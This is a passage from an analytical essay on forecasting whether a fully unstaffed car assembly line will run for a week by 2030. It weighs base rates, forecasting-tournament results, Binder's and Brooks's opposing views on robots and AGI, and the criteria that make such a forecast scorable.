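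A forecaster should also treat the lack of news about a planned line as evidence. Xiaomi needed almost four years from announcing its Changping phone plant to mass production there, and only four years remain until the end of 2030. A car maker that was going to succeed by then would probably be planning the line already, and investors or suppliers would probably have heard about it. If the lack of news is half as likely when the event is coming as when it is not, combining this with the ratio of three gives odds of 3 to 18, or 14 percent.

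The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence repeatedly. Robots that fold shirts, make espresso and build boxes all use similar training methods, so their results are closely related. Multiplying starting odds of 1 to 9 by three for each result would give 27 to 9, or 75 percent, which is far too high.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the starting chance and on the combined strength of the evidence:

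| Starting chance | Evidence half as likely if the event is coming | 1.5 times likelier | 3 times likelier | 10 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| 10% | 5% | 14% | 25% | 53% |
| 17% | 9% | 23% | 38% | 67% |

Reasonable people could disagree by a factor of three about the starting chance, but the evidence makes a bigger difference. Someone who thinks recent AI progress has overturned the old limits on robots will use the right-hand column, regardless of what happened at GM's Hamtramck plant.

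### Forecasts that were too slow about AI

The strongest reason to distrust the old record is that forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake about AI. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts on AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By the time the organisers scored the first results, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives these examples:

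| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Four AI results, including the Olympiad (average chance given to what happened) | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
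| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tons | 0.60 million tons | 0.01 million tons |

The forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress and greatly overestimated progress in the two climate technologies. Experts expected 60 times as much carbon capture as there was. An unstaffed car production line needs both better AI and a lot of new physical equipment, so it is unclear which error a forecaster should correct for. Two climate technologies are also too few to show that people generally overestimate how fast hardware will progress, although the robot forecasts of the 1980s were also too optimistic.

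Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat the two simple methods of assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The first method did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster using it would answer "no" to the question about the car line.

The second method gives different dates depending on which trend is used. At Volkswagen's Wolfsburg plant, the share of assembly workers doing manual work on the product fell from 73 to 69 percent between 1978 and 2015. At that rate it would take more than 600 years to reach zero. The trend in what AI can do suggests a far earlier date. Much of the disagreement about factories is over which trend will determine the other.

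### Is control the main obstacle?

The economic case for fast automation is strongest if better control software would be enough to make existing robots useful. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that it would. Damon Binder works at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. His argument runs as follows:

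1. An AI that could do every remote job would need real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so it could also operate a robot.
2. Hardware is not the bottleneck. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine under competent control can do skilled work.
3. Robots would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.
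4. Robots could build more robots and factories, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit production.

To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. The transition would be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about this work, he maintains that growth could be this fast even under heavy regulation.

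Binder's argument clearly weakens the evidence from past failures. AI that could spot VW's damaged screws, check GM's faulty software and recover from its own mistakes would have prevented much of the trouble. If such AI would have prevented half of the eight failures, only four remain relevant, and Laplace's rule gives a 17 percent chance of success instead of 10 percent. AI would have helped less at Foxconn, where the target of a million robots was impossible from the start.

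However, the whole argument depends on AGI, and Binder does not predict when it will arrive, writing that nobody knows whether it will be 2030 or 2050. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AGI arrives early enough to affect whether a car line runs for a week without people by 2030. If the chance of such a week is 50 percent with early AGI and 5 percent without it, the overall chance is 14 percent. Raising the chance of early AGI to 50 percent brings the overall chance to about 28 percent. Someone could therefore accept all of Binder's reasoning and still doubt that a car line will run unstaffed for a week by 2030.

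### Brooks's doubts about robot hands

Brooks disagrees that the hardware is ready. He has built humanoid robots since 1992, and a company he founded sold thousands of legless humanoids for use in factories. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that robot makers are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids largely on video of people doing tasks, but video does not record what the hands feel.

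Brooks describes an experiment from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although she could still see the matches and move her fingers. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors that respond to light pressure. He adds that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, so most robots still use two parallel jaws.

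He also answers the argument that large amounts of data have solved similar problems before. AI learned to recognise speech and images using methods that engineers had developed over decades for recording and transmitting them. There is no comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back.

In March 2025 Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in practical use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He has a better record than most people who make such predictions. On January 1, 2018 he published a long list of dated forecasts on self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the forecasts held up well but were "a little too optimistic".

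That record deserves some caution. Many of his forecasts have the form "no earlier than" a given year, so they come true whenever progress is slow. He also scores them himself, and in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) he marked seven as correct or wrong before their dates had arrived. He has an interest in the outcome because his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to compete with humanoid robot companies for money, though he held similar views in 2018.

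Brooks says he did not foresee how quickly flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later, which he calculates as growth of 38 percent a year. American robot forecasters of the early 1980s expected similar growth and were wrong. Hardware can grow that fast, but such growth is a bad default assumption.

Some recent robot trials bear on the disagreement between Binder and Brooks. In the blind comparison of four models, a person steering the robot arm moved objects about seven times as fast as the best AI model. Both used the same arm, so most of the gap came from control, as Binder would expect. But the test's makers also put the best model at 5 percent of human throughput. If they were comparing it with people working by hand, a model that matched the person steering the arm would still reach only about 35 percent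 of the speed of someone working by hand.

At Siemens, people operating a robot by remote control found it too hard to demonstrate how to curl a bag to fit a box. This supports Brooks's argument, because the hardware could not do the job even under human control.

Neither side's argument settles the question about the car line, because a line does not need humanlike hands. Engineers could attach tools directly to robot arms, as Binder suggests, and redesign the car so nothing has to be threaded through a narrow gap. Even if Brooks is right about hands in 2036, a car line could have run for a week without people by then.

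### What better AI would not speed up

Even with very capable AI, the pace of automation would depend on how quickly companies and machines change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but think human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. The November essay announces a research organisation they are founding. One of its examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but companies still have to test the drugs in clinical trials that take years.

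Kapoor and colleagues want to study how institutions could remove such bottlenecks, which they do not regard as permanent, and they are not defending slow change. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Their position gives no date or threshold for factories, so nobody can score it as a forecast. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were also transformative.

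The factory record supports their argument well. Jaikumar's comparison of machining systems and the 1989 study of car plants found that results depended heavily on how companies organised the work around their machines. VW had to negotiate its automation target with its works council and the metalworkers' union. AI could draft the plans and train the staff, but people would still have to agree to the plans.

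Three physical limits also apply:

- Reliability: in Figure's trial at BMW, the robots' forearms broke more often than any other part. Software can reduce the strain on a cable, but it can't stop the cable from wearing out, and engineers need months of running to find out how long a new part lasts.
- Product changes: making a car easier for robots to assemble usually means waiting for a new model. Car makers keep models for several years, so most would have at most one opportunity before the end of 2030.
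- Replacement of old equipment: companies keep machines for decades. This would greatly slow the spread of unstaffed assembly, but it would not prevent one company from building one new line.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types of robot. That is about 26 percent a year, almost the same as the growth in American robot numbers in the 1980s. For humanoids, the scarcest components are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of these gears would limit production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, which is about 30 times current output and far more robots than one car line needs.

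The limits are more serious for Binder's wider forecast. He expects robot production to rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years of AGI. Output would have to double every six or seven months to grow from about 17,000 humanoids a year to ten million in five years. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully humanlike prototype to at least 100 million affordable, easily repaired robots.

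Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), expects even slower change. He writes that new software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely and that hardware takes longer. He watched a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and in 2026 the leading American robotaxi company, Waymo, had a licence for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. This answer is weak because the reader could be right this time, and Binder notes that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet.

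Much of this disagreement would disappear if each side gave a date. Binder argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by only a few years, which he calls a rounding error beside the uncertainty about AGI. That is reasonable for a forecast about the century, but when a prediction has only four years left, a delay of that length can determine whether it comes true.

For the 2030 question, a chance of 10 percent or somewhat less therefore seems easier to defend than 25 percent, mainly because little time remains to design, build and debug a line that nobody seems to have announced. This reasoning would be much weaker for 2040, since companies would have time for several new models and attempts.

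### How to write a forecast that someone can score

Public forecasting platforms can help, because many people update their estimates on the same question. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots*, which opened in January 2024, at one point gave Tesla a 33 percent chance of doing so by the end of 2027. That estimate may not reflect Tesla's recent progress towards mass production. The title also shows why platforms need detailed rules, since a company could be "able to" make a million robots a year while making only a few hundred.

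A forecast of unstaffed production needs clear terms on five points.

A car maker could empty its assembly hall by paying a supplier across the road to assemble dashboards, doors and wiring by hand. A forecast of a factory without workers should therefore specify which work must happen on site, and count the areas where parts are delivered and faulty cars are repaired as part of the site.

It is far easier for a factory line to run unattended for one good week than to do so dependably. Suppose a line has 200 stations and its stops come at random. To have a 90 percent chance of getting through a particular 80-hour week without anyone entering, the line would have to average about 760 hours between stops that need a person on the spot, which means each station would have to average 17 years between visits. If the company tried every week for 50 weeks, it would have a 90 percent chance of succeeding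 at least once with an average of only 26 hours between such stops, or seven months between visits to each station. A forecaster who cares about normal production should ask whether a line will run unattended for four consecutive weeks, or in what share of all weeks in a year it will do so.

A forecast of lights-out factories should specify whether remote help counts as an intervention, set a limit on it, and require the company to report both the number of interventions and the hours of help. Brooks complains that the meaning of "driverless" has changed since 2018. Waymo's cars have no driver inside, but remote staff can give them instructions, customer agents take calls, and gig workers go out to do things such as closing a door a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for remote help at once that the delays added to traffic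 jams. A factory with a few remote helpers could have the same problem if one software fault stopped every robot.

A forecast of automated car production should specify a minimum number of cars, a production speed and a range of versions, and should limit the share of cars that workers may repair afterwards. Otherwise, a line that very slowly builds one stripped-down version of a car could satisfy it.

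The forecast should name a person or organisation outside the company to check door records, remote-control logs and the cars' serial numbers, and state what happens if the company refuses access. It should also specify whether a deadline such as "by 2030" means before the start or the end of that year.

Applied to the car line, with thresholds that another forecaster might set differently, the result looks like this:

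| Term | Scorable version |
|---|---|
| Deadline | The week ends on or before December 31, 2030 |
| Boundary | The whole final-assembly hall, including parts delivery and repair areas; machines there fit the powertrain, wiring, windows, seats and trim |
| Duration | 80 scheduled hours over five consecutive days |
| Interventions | Nobody enters during those hours; remote staff control machines for no more than eight hours in total |
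| Product | At least 1,000 cars for sale, in at least three versions, at 90 percent or more of the line's planned speed; no more than 5 percent need manual repair afterwards |
| Verification | An independent auditor, named in advance, publishes the entry records and remote-control hours; without access, the answer is no |

The forecaster should also give a probability, so that others can measure its accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If no line qualifies, a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01 and one of 25 percent scores about 0.06. If a line does qualify, the same forecasts score 0.81 and about 0.56. One result isn't enough to tell which forecaster had the better method, so it helps to ask the same question about a single shift, a weekend and a month,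 with deadlines in different years.
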